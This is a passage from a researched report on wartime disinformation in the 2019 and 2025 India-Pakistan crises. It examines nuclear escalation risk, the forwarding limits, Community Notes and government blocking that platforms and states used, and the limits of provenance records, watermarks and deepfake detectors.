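| Belief is a third as likely | 0.0003 | 3.0% |

Real forgeries are not independent of one another, which can push the answer either way. One fake can make another more believable, as when the Karachi Port Trust's hijacked account seemed to confirm what Indian television was already reporting. A flood of fakes can also delay the correction of each one. But a fake that fact-checkers expose early can make people suspicious of later ones, and copies of one rumour aren't really separate attempts.

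Forgeries in the same crisis also share its conditions, so the risk can be very high in a few crises even if the average is low. Suppose that in nine crises out of ten no forgery can succeed, because leaders have time to check, and that in the tenth each forgery has a 0.009 chance. The average chance per forgery is still 0.0009. With 100 forgeries in a crisis, the overall chance of at least one success falls from 8.6% to about 6%, but in the dangerous crisis it is about 60%.

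The result also depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check. Halving all five figures would lower the chance over 100 attempts to about 0.3%, and doubling them would raise it to about 95%.

### Why analysts disagree about the nuclear risk

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quoted in The Tribune, warned that AI-enabled disinformation in May 2025 "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly with a direct nuclear confrontation. This is a judgement about what might have happened. General Dwivedi's statement is evidence against it, but not conclusive, because he was describing what one Pakistani officer said on one channel, and Pakistan's prime minister had reportedly called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons.

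*Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (Hersman, 2020) describes two ways disinformation could cause a sudden nuclear crisis. In a "fake-out", leaders act hastily before anyone exposes the falsehood. In the second, leaders know that a report is false or incomplete but act anyway, because the public believes it and they fear looking weak. Better intelligence would prevent only the first. Secrecy makes the second worse, since a government may be unable to publish the classified evidence that would convince its own citizens.

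Cimbala and Lowther worry that a leader who suspects an enemy has corrupted the warning systems may strike while some of the information still seems reliable. They argue that Cold War leaders could wait because they trusted their information. Their argument is mainly about the United States and Russia, and the American wargames give it little support, since players who feared hacking did not rush to strike first.

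Sceptics reply that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and do so for political reasons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would hand such a decision to a machine or follow its advice against his own judgement. This is a good answer to fears of an automated launch, but a human could still decide on the basis of a fake. The article itself lists deception among the real dangers. According to the article, deepfakes have already misled heads of state, and leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. It gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and then had time to drop them.

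Sceptics can make a better argument from the record in South Asia. According to a February 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, Indian and Pakistani leaders have "rather adeptly managed and contained escalation" once the initial violence was over. It adds that India, the larger and richer country, has a clear interest in keeping any conflict non-nuclear. None of the two countries' six militarised crises since their 1998 nuclear tests became a major war. But six crises are a small sample. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of a major war, there would still have been a 53% chance of avoiding one in all six.

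Ordinary checks are another reason to agree with the sceptics, at least when there is time to make them. A forgery is very unlikely to cause a nuclear launch by itself, because it would have to get past many checks and the judgement of a committee first.

The sceptics' case is weaker for conventional strikes. On the night of 9 May 2025, officers were already considering an attack, so a false warning would only have needed to make them launch it sooner. They might never have learned that the warning was false.

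## What platforms and governments did to limit the spread

An officer may act on a false report within hours, so a correction has to arrive just as quickly. Few of the measures that companies and governments used in 2019 and 2025 worked that fast, and some also suppressed accurate reports.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp's encryption prevents the company from picking out false messages, so it can only make all messages harder to pass on. In July 2018, after rumours on WhatsApp had led to lynchings in India, the company began testing a limit on how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. The limit was five in India and 20 elsewhere, according to Fortune (2018). On 21 January 2019, just over three weeks before the Pulwama bombing, the company extended the limit of five to every country, according to an update to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018).

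Garimella and Eckles found that the number of false images in political groups still peaked during the crisis, but nobody knows how high the peak would have been without the forwarding limit. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this kind of question with a simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They collected data from 5,839 public political groups in India, with about 363,000 users, and linked any two groups that shared a member. In the simulation, one user starts with a false message. Everyone in a group that receives it is exposed and has a set chance of passing it on, and the forwarding limit caps the number of groups each person can send it to.

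In a simulation by Melo and colleagues, a forwarding limit of five slowed a message at least tenfold compared with WhatsApp's original limit of 256, but a very contagious message still reached the whole network. When they added the real time gaps between posts in Indian groups, about 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five. The Karachi port rumour of May 2025 had about ten hours to spread before the port denied it. The simulation probably exaggerates the speed for WhatsApp as a whole, because it is based on public political groups, which share many members, unlike family groups. Melo and colleagues also chose the probability that a user forwards a message rather than measuring it.

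In April 2020 WhatsApp tightened its rule again, so that users could forward a message that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp (2020) said that its earlier limits had cut forwarding worldwide by 25%. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports WhatsApp's claim that the new rule cut highly forwarded messages by 70% within two weeks. Both figures come from WhatsApp and include true messages as well as false ones.

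*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) examines messages sent while these limits were in force. About 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh shared data from 5,953 groups, covering October 2023 to June 2024. The researchers tracked copies of the same item between groups. They estimated that a group passed misinformation to an average of 3.68 further groups, in chains averaging 4.86 steps, compared with 2.85 groups and 4.50 steps for ordinary messages.

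These small differences multiply at every step. By the last step, misinformation would reach about 560 new groups (3.68 to the power of 4.86), and an ordinary message about 110. That fits the study's estimate that harmful messages, which include hate speech and propaganda, reach about five times as many people as normal ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fact-checker had labelled only messages already marked "forwarded many times". Harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as other viral messages. False messages still travel far, but the study has no data from before the limits, so it can't show how much further they would have gone without them.

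The main drawback is that the limits slow every message. During an air raid, they would restrict accurate warnings about where to shelter as much as they restrict rumours.

### Facebook's fact-checkers in 2019

Facebook could see what people posted, so it could act against particular claims. It relied on outside fact-checkers, and in February 2019 it increased the number of its Indian partners from two to seven. According to Reuters' *Despite being exposed, fake news thrives on social media*, when a partner rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and warned anyone who tried to share it, but did not stop them. The company said this reduced the circulation of debunked posts by more than 80%. It deleted posts only if they broke other rules, such as the ban on inciting violence.

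Speed mattered in limiting the spread, as a video posted two weeks after Pulwama shows. In its audio, the BJP's president seemed to say that the party needed a war for the coming election. Within 24 hours, BOOM showed that the audio had been spliced together from old interviews. By the time Facebook deleted the video, it had more than 2.5 million views and 150,000 shares. Reuters later found at least four edited copies on Facebook, all of which users could share without seeing a warning.

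Alt News found that three of Facebook's seven partners, India Today, Dainik Jagran and Newsmobile, had also published false reports after Pulwama. India Today had presented a 2017 video as footage of the Balakot raid, and a photoshopped picture as the dead organiser of the bombing. All three had reported that the raid killed 300 militants, a number the government had not officially given.

The three cases differ in seriousness. Newsmobile's only listed error about the crisis was the unverified death toll. Facebook's partner was Vishvas News, a separate fact-checking service in the same media group as the newspaper Dainik Jagran. The newspaper's mistakes do not prove that Vishvas News did poor work, but they gave readers a reason to distrust the labels. Alt News found that in most cases the outlets had neither withdrawn nor clarified their reports.

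Trushar Barot, who led Facebook's work against fake news in India, tweeted after Pulwama, "I've never seen anything like this before". Facebook India had only 11 or 12 people checking content at the time of the 2019 election, according to a New York Times report cited in The National Interest's *Dangerous Political Agendas in India and Pakistan are Being Promoted Via Twitter* (2020).

### The account removals of April 2019

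On 1 April 2019, a month after Pakistan returned the captured Indian pilot, Facebook removed three networks of accounts that had misled people about who ran them. Nathaniel Gleicher, its head of cybersecurity policy, explained that the company was acting against the networks' behaviour and not against what they posted. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Spam From India and Pakistan*, gives these figures:

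| People Facebook linked to the network | Pages, groups and accounts removed | Followers of its pages | Spending on Facebook ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of ISPR, the Pakistani military's media wing | 103 | 2.8 million | $1,100 |
| People associated with an IT cell of India's Congress party | 687 | 206,000 | $39,000 |
| People associated with Silver Touch, an Indian IT firm | 15 | 2.6 million | $70,000 |

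Facebook removed another 321 Indian pages and accounts for spam. The network linked to Congress had the most accounts but by far the fewest followers. Gleicher did not say that the Silver Touch network worked for the BJP, although the sample posts he published praise Modi. The news report *Facebook removes fake accounts tied to Indian political parties, Pakistan's military* (Bengali and Sahi, 2019) tied the Indian accounts to both leading parties.

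Facebook gave the names of the Pakistani pages to outside researchers shortly before removing them. According to DFRLab's *Pakistan Army's Covert Social Network*, some of the pages posed as Kashmiri activist groups, and the network mocked India aggressively after Pulwama. The biggest page had 1.6 million followers, but its posts typically drew a few hundred to a few thousand reactions.

DFRLab could not confirm from public evidence that ISPR employees ran the pages, though it found the content consistent with that claim. Pakistani security sources denied that ISPR controlled the accounts, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Blocked Facebook accounts not controlled by ISPR* (2019). Facebook probably had better evidence than either, such as login records, but outsiders could not check it.

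The removals came too late to affect the crisis. Some of the Pakistani pages were more than seven years old, and Gleicher wrote that Facebook had found the networks while preparing for India's election. Removing a network can still make the next crisis a little calmer, because the network's owners have to build a new audience.

### How Community Notes selects a note

By 2025 X relied heavily on its own users for corrections. Any volunteer in the Community Notes programme can rate a proposed note, and those with a good enough record as raters can write notes themselves. X does not publish a note merely because most raters like it. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the method, which Twitter developed before it became X. Software tries to predict every rating with this formula:

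predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The software works out all the terms on the right from the ratings. "Helpfulness" is the approval that remains after the software accounts for lenient raters and for people who like notes that suit their views. X publishes a note only if this remainder is large enough.

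Suppose, in an invented example, that the average rating is 0.5 and all raters are equally lenient. Indian raters have a viewpoint of +1 and Pakistani raters −1. Somebody writes a note correcting a false report of an Indian victory. If every Pakistani rates it helpful and every Indian rates it unhelpful, a slant of −0.5 explains all the ratings:

- Pakistani raters: 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1
- Indian raters: 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

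The note's helpfulness is therefore zero, and it stays hidden even if it is accurate. If both groups had rated it helpful, its slant would have been zero and its helpfulness 0.5. A note that only Pakistanis have rated also has to wait until someone with a different viewpoint approves it, as the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Community Notes and the South Asian Misinformation Crisis* (2025) explains.

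The software infers viewpoints from past ratings, not nationality, so the problem arises only if Indians and Pakistanis have disagreed about earlier notes, as they probably have. The rule also guards against a risk of simple majority voting. India has far more internet users than Pakistan, so a majority vote could let Indian partisans attach notes to accurate Pakistani posts.

A shortage of raters causes further delay. Trusted Information Alliance's *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025) counted 2,241 notes in ten Indian languages, including Urdu, from the programme's launch to early December 2025, about 0.09% of all notes. Only 55 were public, and 1,928 were still waiting for more ratings, a status that covers both notes that few people have rated and notes on which raters disagree. Of the 544 notes in Urdu, nine were public.

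The Center for the Study of Organized Hate suggests translating notes by machine so that speakers of other languages can rate them. This could help in a war, because an American could confirm that a video showed a plane crash in Philadelphia without taking sides over Kashmir.

### Notes and chatbots in May 2025

Khan and colleagues examined 437 misleading posts on X from the 2025 conflict. Only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, and 179 (41%) came from verified accounts. X sells verification and gives verified accounts extra prominence. Because the sample was based on existing fact-checks, notes were probably even rarer on falsehoods that nobody had debunked.

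Some posts got notes much faster than others. ISD found that an old photograph of a crashed Indian jet got one within 10 minutes, and the Philadelphia video, which people shared as proof of an attack on Karachi, got one within 40 minutes. The Pakistani government's post containing video game footage went more than 20 hours without a note, and the original claim that Karachi port was "in ashes" never got one.

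Even a fast note did not always last or stop a post from spreading. The one on the photograph had disappeared by 27 May without explanation. X withdraws a note automatically if later ratings reduce its score, which may be what happened. The Philadelphia video reached 2.9 million views despite its early note. ISD does not say how many of those views came before the note appeared, and later viewers could at least read the correction. In tests on Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes were significantly less likely to reshare the posts. But notes on X do not reach television viewers, and the Karachi story was appearing on television within minutes.

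Notes are slow in other countries too. According to DDIA's *Inside X's Community Notes*, a study of more than 1.7 million notes, X publishes fewer than 10% of them. The average time to publication fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, still longer than the May fighting lasted. Fortune (2025) reports that the share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, as volunteers submitted more of them. In a comment to Meta's Oversight Board, ISD (2025) described rater participation as stagnating, probably because volunteers rarely see their efforts make a difference.

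Many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, instead. It answers in seconds, whether or not Indians and Pakistanis agree. But it was wrong about Karachi, and ISD found that it verified some claims only days after they first appeared. In the first hours of a battle, a chatbot has little information except out-of-date training data and posts that may be false.

In one reply, Grok wrote that "both sides' conflicting narratives make the situation complex". That was unhelpful, but reasonable for a question such as how many aircraft India had lost. Grok did more harm when it gave confident but wrong answers.

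### Blocking by the two governments

India blocked about a dozen Pakistani YouTube channels, including Dawn's, soon after the Pahalgam killings. Once the fighting started, it ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts for users in India. The Reuters Institute says the accounts belonged to influential Pakistanis, Kashmiris and some Indians. Global Voices gives the same number but says they were all Pakistani accounts on YouTube, Meta and X. X's announcement on 8 May concerned accounts on X, which supports the Reuters Institute's version.

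The government later told parliament that it had also blocked more than 1,400 web addresses during the operation. It said they carried false, misleading or anti-India material, mostly from Pakistani accounts, and provocative content about India's armed forces. India's Information Technology Act allows such blocking on grounds that include national security and public order. The government gave the same grounds when it asked YouTube to block four Bangladeshi news channels.

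X complied but objected publicly. It said it faced heavy fines and the imprisonment of its local staff if it refused, that most of the orders did not identify any unlawful posts, and that blocking whole accounts was censorship. X has a commercial interest in resisting such orders, but its complaint about missing reasons is serious, because people cannot easily appeal if they are not told what they did wrong.

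The blocks also affected credible journalists. Anuradha Bhasin, editor-in-chief of the Kashmir Times, lost access to her X account. The Wire was unavailable for about 24 hours, until it agreed to remove its story about Pakistan's claim to have downed a Rafale. It called the order "unfair". Pakistan had downed at least one Rafale, so the government had suppressed an accurate report about the most disputed question of the conflict.

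Blocking enemy accounts for a few days can be defended, because Indians who could not see Pakistani users celebrating the fake capture of an Indian pilot had one less reason to demand revenge. But many of the falsehoods Indians saw came from Indian accounts and Indian television, which were not the main targets of the blocking orders. Indians also lost access to Pakistani reporters, who were well placed to say that Karachi was quiet and there had been no coup.

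Pakistan's government did the opposite. On 7 May 2025, the day of India's first strikes, it lifted a ban on X that had been in place since February 2024. Khan and colleagues quote India Today, which wrote that Pakistan wanted to "amplify propaganda", and the Pakistani channel Samaa, which said the aim was to "counter India's narrative". Both descriptions suggest the government wanted more Pakistani voices on X, whether or not their posts were accurate. Lifting the ban also made it easier for ordinary people in Karachi to post that their port was still standing.

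Pakistan kept its broader controls on speech. According to Global Voices, it used its cybercrime law to arrest a senior official at the national identity database agency over anti-army remarks in a WhatsApp group. India arrested the Kashmiri journalist Hilal Mir, accusing him of spreading "distorted content".

### Plans for the next crisis

Social media companies have joint procedures for removing violent extremist material after an attack. ISD points out that they have nothing similar for false reports during a war, and proposes a crisis protocol. Under it, companies would bring in extra staff who know the region and its languages, and give outsiders a fast way to report false claims that are spreading. They would also stop boosting provably false posts, particularly from verified accounts, and stop paying people who repeatedly publish them.

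On the night of 8 May 2025, such a team could have telephoned the port in Karachi and then limited the spread of the "in ashes" post before it received most of its 2 million views. Claims about secret military losses would be much harder to check, because the only people who know the answer may be lying. ISD also wants companies to coordinate better with the authorities, though it recognises that governments may refuse to clarify matters during military operations. In an India-Pakistan crisis, the authorities are also the two combatants, and each has reasons to call the other's accurate reports false.

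The Center for the Study of Organized Hate wants X to publish its crisis plan in advance, stating what counts as a crisis and which rules will change during one. Meta and YouTube describe their emergency teams publicly, but X has disclosed so little that the European Commission had to demand the information under EU law. Publishing the rules beforehand would make it harder for a government to dictate them once fighting begins.

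### New rules in 2026

India's rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover audio and video that AI or other software has created or altered to look real. Companies that offer AI tools must label what the tools produce and attach identifying data to the file. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer and label synthetic uploads. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an official or court order, down from 36 hours.

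A three-hour deadline for removing content is short enough to matter in a conflict like that of May 2025. But critics such as the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argue that it leaves companies no time to examine an order properly, so they will delete whatever the government names. The same government did little to correct false reports of Indian victories in 2025. The labelling rules also do not apply to recycled footage.

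X's new policy is narrower. Since March 2026, users who post AI-generated war videos without disclosing this lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. This should deter people like the man in Pakistan who ran 31 accounts during the Iran war, but not partisans or intelligence agencies, who do not post for the money. X also relies partly on Community Notes to identify the videos, which can delay penalties when notes are slow to appear.

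There is little public evidence of how strictly anyone enforces these rules. In 2025, X banned synthetic media likely to cause "widespread confusion on public issues", yet two popular copies of the fake Chaudhry admission were still online four days after the ceasefire. In August 2026, six months after India's rules took effect, an AI-altered video of Pakistan's defence minister was circulating as real, though it is impossible to tell from one video how many others the platforms removed or labelled. Slow removal is also a problem, since viewers could have saved copies of the short-lived July 2026 videos of Indian soldiers long before any removal order arrived.

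In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers with a system like Community Notes, starting in the United States. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, later asked for comments on extending the change to other countries. In December 2025 the Trusted Information Alliance, which represents Indian fact-checkers, argued that notes should supplement their work rather than replace it.

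The fact-checkers have an interest in keeping Meta's support, but evidence also supports their case. The alliance cites research by Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, which found that X publishes 12% of the notes that cite fact-checkers, compared with 8.3% of all notes, and publishes them 90 minutes sooner. If Meta stopped supporting fact-checkers, volunteers would have fewer fact-checks to cite. Relying on volunteers alone would be particularly hard in India. Of the 1,264 notes that X users had written in Hindi by December 2025, only 40 were public.

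## Provenance records, watermarks and detection

Anyone who corrects a false post, whether a volunteer on X or a professional fact-checker, needs evidence that the picture or recording is old, altered or invented. Provenance records can show where a file came from. Watermarks can show that a particular company's AI produced it. Detectors look for traces of AI in files that carry no mark. Watermarks and detectors deal only with synthetic media, but most of the false material in May 2025 was recycled footage.

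### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three others began the work in 2021. Users see the records under the name Content Credentials. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a photograph from a camera that supports the standard. The process has five steps:

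1. The camera calculates a hash, a fixed-length code that depends on the contents of the picture. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
2. The camera lists facts about the picture, such as the camera model and the fact that the image is newly created. The list includes the hash, which ties it to this picture and no other.
3. The camera signs the list with a private key, a secret code that only the signer should have. A certificate from an approved company links the key to the signer. An online service can add a trusted time-stamp.
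4. If somebody later crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new record with a new hash and signature. The new record describes the crop and refers back to the camera's record.
5. A viewer's software checks the signature with the signer's public key, which anyone can obtain, and checks the certificate against C2PA's list of trusted issuers. Then it calculates the hash again. If the result matches the hash in the latest record, the file has not changed since the last signature.

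When a file has been cropped, the viewer's software usually cannot repeat the last check on the camera's original, because the cropped file does not contain that original. As C2PA explains, the editing software checks the original when adding it to the new record and saves the result, so the viewer has to trust that software.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file, but not that the contents are true, as C2PA (2025) stresses. A camera signs photographs of staged scenes and real air raids alike. The key usually belongs to the camera or the software, so the record need not reveal who took the picture. That protects a photographer in Kashmir who fears arrest, but gives a newsroom less information for verifying the picture.

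For recycled footage, the time-stamp is the most useful part of a provenance record. The Philadelphia plane crash that X users presented as an attack on Karachi happened in January 2025, so a time-stamp from that week would have shown that the video was too old to be of the attack. But a time-stamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, so an old clip signed for the first time in May gets a May time-stamp.

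Provenance records could also help journalists verify the source of official statements. If Pakistan's military had digitally signed all its videos, journalists could have confirmed which ones it had released, and the unsigned video of General Chaudhry admitting losses would have looked suspicious. However, a signature would not have shown that a denial was honest.

### Missing records and missing labels

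The C2PA standard is voluntary, and pictures from devices that do not support it have no provenance record. Neither does older material, such as the video of an explosion in Iraq that circulated after the Pulwama bombing. It had been on YouTube since 2007, 14 years before work on the standard began. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery, and C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without one.

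Platforms also remove provenance records. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a record identifying it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the record. Only YouTube told users that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to see.

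Platforms usually compress videos, which changes the hash, so a platform that kept the original record would also have to sign a new one for its compressed copy. As a backup, C2PA lets software recognise the picture from an invisible watermark or its visible features and look up the lost record in an online database. This works only if somebody stored the record there and the viewer's software searches for it.

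Some platforms read a file's provenance record when a user uploads it and add their own label. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested this in October 2025 with 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own AI tools.

A second audit in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Platforms miss AI content partly because companies mark files in different ways. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But Meta's AI tagged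 its images differently, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't label some of the images that Instagram recognised.

These were easy tests because the files came from companies that had promised to mark their output and the tester was not trying to hide anything. Neither audit covered WhatsApp or X, where researchers found many of the most viewed falsehoods of May 2025. Twitter belonged to the coalition until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

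### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when a platform strips the attached data. Google's SynthID, for example, changes images, audio and video in ways that people cannot perceive but Google's software can recognise. In text, it adjusts the choice of words to form a statistical pattern.

Watermarking works only if the company that made the AI tool takes part, so a forger could avoid it by choosing a tool that added no mark. Two months after the fighting, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared seven AI companies. Only Google was watermarking text. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not released it, and the institute found no text watermark at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu. Google and Meta watermarked images.

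EBU (2026) reports that OpenAI has adopted SynthID and that Meta and TikTok have released public detectors for their own marks. But each company's detector recognises only material from that company's tools, so a fact-checker may have to try several. If none of them finds a mark, the picture could still come from another company's AI, or its mark could be too damaged to read. Heavy compression or editing can damage SynthID, and in July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped.

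Since 2 August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required AI companies to offer public detection tools. That month, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies for the article *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that identified every test image from its own AI.

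Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than finding none, but it can still mislead. Google also watermarks pictures that its AI has only altered, so a genuine photograph of aircraft wreckage could test positive if somebody had sharpened it with that AI. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* raises the possibility that people will pass off human-made material as AI-generated. Either would help a government that wanted to deny losing a jet.

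### Automated detectors

Detectors that do not rely on watermarks work without help from the company that made the AI tool. Some look for faint patterns in the pixels, and others look for unnatural changes between frames. Newer ones use a vision-language model, an AI system that can interpret pictures and text, to judge whether a scene is plausible. Most give each file a score, and the user sets the threshold for an alarm.

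Detectors do much better on laboratory datasets than on material from social media. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) reports that some detectors score 99.6% on a standard dataset but do far worse on clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) used a collection of deepfakes shared online in 2024. In the original tests on that collection, three open-source detectors were right 61% to 69% of the time and the best commercial one 82%. Castaneda and colleagues raised one of the open-source methods to 81% by tuning it better, so poor settings caused some of the earlier errors.

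Deepfakes seem harder to detect in video than in still images. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested commercial tools on real political deepfakes and found that several did reasonably well on images but much worse on video.

Sharing makes detection harder still, because platforms compress a video each time somebody uploads it. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 real and AI-manipulated videos after simulating repeated sharing on platforms including WhatsApp and X. When each detector was set to flag only 1% of real videos by mistake, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

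WaveRep, one of the best detectors, also got worse as videos were repeatedly copied and compressed. A detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 before compression to close to 0.5 after five rounds, because compression had removed the faint patterns it relies on.

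A single round of compression can do less damage. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes a detector that still averaged an AUC of about 0.97 on one dataset after moderate compression. Journalists may therefore learn more by testing a video obtained from the person who first posted it than by testing a copy forwarded on WhatsApp.

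Liu and colleagues found that the detection rates of two leading detectors based on vision-language models were about 13 percentage points lower when the fake videos showed war, crime, disasters or surveillance footage. Real footage of such scenes is often blurry and chaotic, so a fake needs fewer accurate details to look real. Ordinary camera faults, such as grainy pictures in low light or a lens repeatedly refocusing, also made some detectors flag far more real videos as fake. A genuine phone video of a night-time air raid could easily have both faults.

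Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested detectors on fake videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They made the fakes by having nine AI video generators continue from the first frames of 1,830 real clips. Conventional detectors did little better than guessing. Detectors based on models trained specifically for this task caught 46% of the fakes on average, but only 1.4% after simulated sharing on social media.

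### Hindi, Urdu and other South Asian languages

A detector trained on English speech may be useless for a fake recording in Hindi or Urdu. In *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on English recordings. It was right 94% of the time on similar English material, but only 48% of the time on a collection in 12 Indian languages, including Hindi and Urdu. Training the same detector on the Indian languages raised its accuracy there to 91%, and a system the researchers designed reached 98%. The weakness therefore comes mostly from the training data and can be fixed.

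The researchers made the fakes in that test by passing real recordings through AI audio software, not by inventing speeches by generals, so results on actual political deepfakes could be different.

*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's paper on its own detector, reports that the detector missed only 17 of 741,594 fake clips in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. But the test included no real speech, so it could not measure false alarms, and a program that called every clip fake would have missed none.

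### How well people do

People are not much better at detecting fakes. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 225 volunteers watched 22 clips, 12 of them AI-manipulated, and were right 54.7% of the time, about the same as if they had called every clip fake (54.5%). They missed more than half of the fakes and wrongly rejected about a third of the real clips. The 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the students. The researchers had compressed the clips and removed some visible clues, so people may do better on unaltered copies.

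How often people spot a fake also depends on the AI tool that made it. Reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues recognised 69% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 53% of those from commercial ones, and 41% of those from one commercial generator, Seedance 2.0. Daepp and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most people cannot tell AI-generated text, audio and images from real material.

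These studies asked people to judge clips only by looking at them. A fact-checker can also search for the original, call a witness or ask who first posted the video.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if synthetic media is rare. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 clips during a crisis and 2% of them are synthetic. Its detector catches 90% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 180 synthetic clips and 490 others.

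- There are 200 synthetic clips, and the detector flags 180 of them.
- There are 9,800 other clips, and the detector flags 490 of them.

That makes 670 alarms, of which 180, or 27%, are right. In general, if *p* is the synthetic share, *d* the share of synthetic clips caught and *f* the share of other clips wrongly flagged, the proportion of alarms that are right is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

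The table shows how the result changes with other figures. Its last row uses the figure for WaveRep, which performed best at a 1% false-alarm rate among the 18 detectors Liu and colleagues tested.

| Synthetic share of 10,000 clips | Synthetic clips caught | Other clips wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 670 | 180 (27%) |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 2,200 | 1,800 (82%) |
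| 2% | 14% | 1% | 126 | 28 (22%) |

The second row shows why detectors are more useful after a person has narrowed the search. If a fact-checker tests only clips that already look suspicious, a larger share of them will be synthetic, so an alarm is more likely to be correct. A platform that scans every upload has a much harder task because a smaller share of its clips are synthetic. In a war, false alarms also give people an excuse to dismiss genuine videos.

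### Testing the tools against May 2025

The next table applies these tools to some of the best-known false items from the 2025 crisis.

| Item | Provenance record | Watermark | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia crash video, shared as an attack on Karachi | Useful if the original had a record that survived | No use | No use, since the video is real |
| Clip from the video game Arma 3 | Useful only if the original had a record that survived | No use | Unreliable, since no AI model made it |
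| AI image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi | Useful if the AI tool attached one that survived | Useful if the AI tool added one | Possibly useful |
| Fake admission by General Chaudhry | Could help identify the original video | Useful if the AI voice tool added one | Possibly useful |
| Text post that Karachi port was "in ashes" | No use | No use | No use |

A detector can make recycled footage more convincing. It would be correct to classify the Philadelphia video as free of AI, but a worried viewer might take that result as confirmation that Karachi was burning. These tools can expose an old clip with a new caption only if the original carried a provenance record or somebody can find the original by searching.

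### How fact-checkers did it by hand

Reverse image searches exposed much of the recycled footage in 2019 and 2025. A fact-checker takes still frames from a video and searches for matching pictures online. If a copy was online before the supposed event, the footage cannot show that event, however genuine it looks. Finding no earlier copy is much weaker evidence that the footage is new, because the search engine may have missed one. BBC Verify found no earlier copies of the photograph of a Rafale's tail fin, which supported the claim that the wreckage was new but could not prove it alone.

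The same method helped with the Chaudhry video, because once fact-checkers had found the original footage, anyone could compare the two versions. ISD reports that open-source analysts, using publicly available material, also confirmed that the video was AI-generated.

Software can help check suspect recordings. When videos appeared to show Modi and two of his ministers apologising to Pakistan, BOOM extracted the audio and ran it through several detectors on Deepfake-o-meter, an open website run by the University at Buffalo, according to the Reuters Institute. Agreement between several detectors is better evidence than one result, but detectors trained mainly on English speech may all make the same mistakes on Hindi.

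Checking by hand takes time. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, told the Reuters Institute that he had examined about 70 separate false posts by the end of 7 May, the first day of the fighting. BOOM has a procedure for publishing its main finding before the full article is ready. Its managing editor, Jency Jacob, said fact-checkers must be both fast and accurate, because they lose credibility if they make a mistake.

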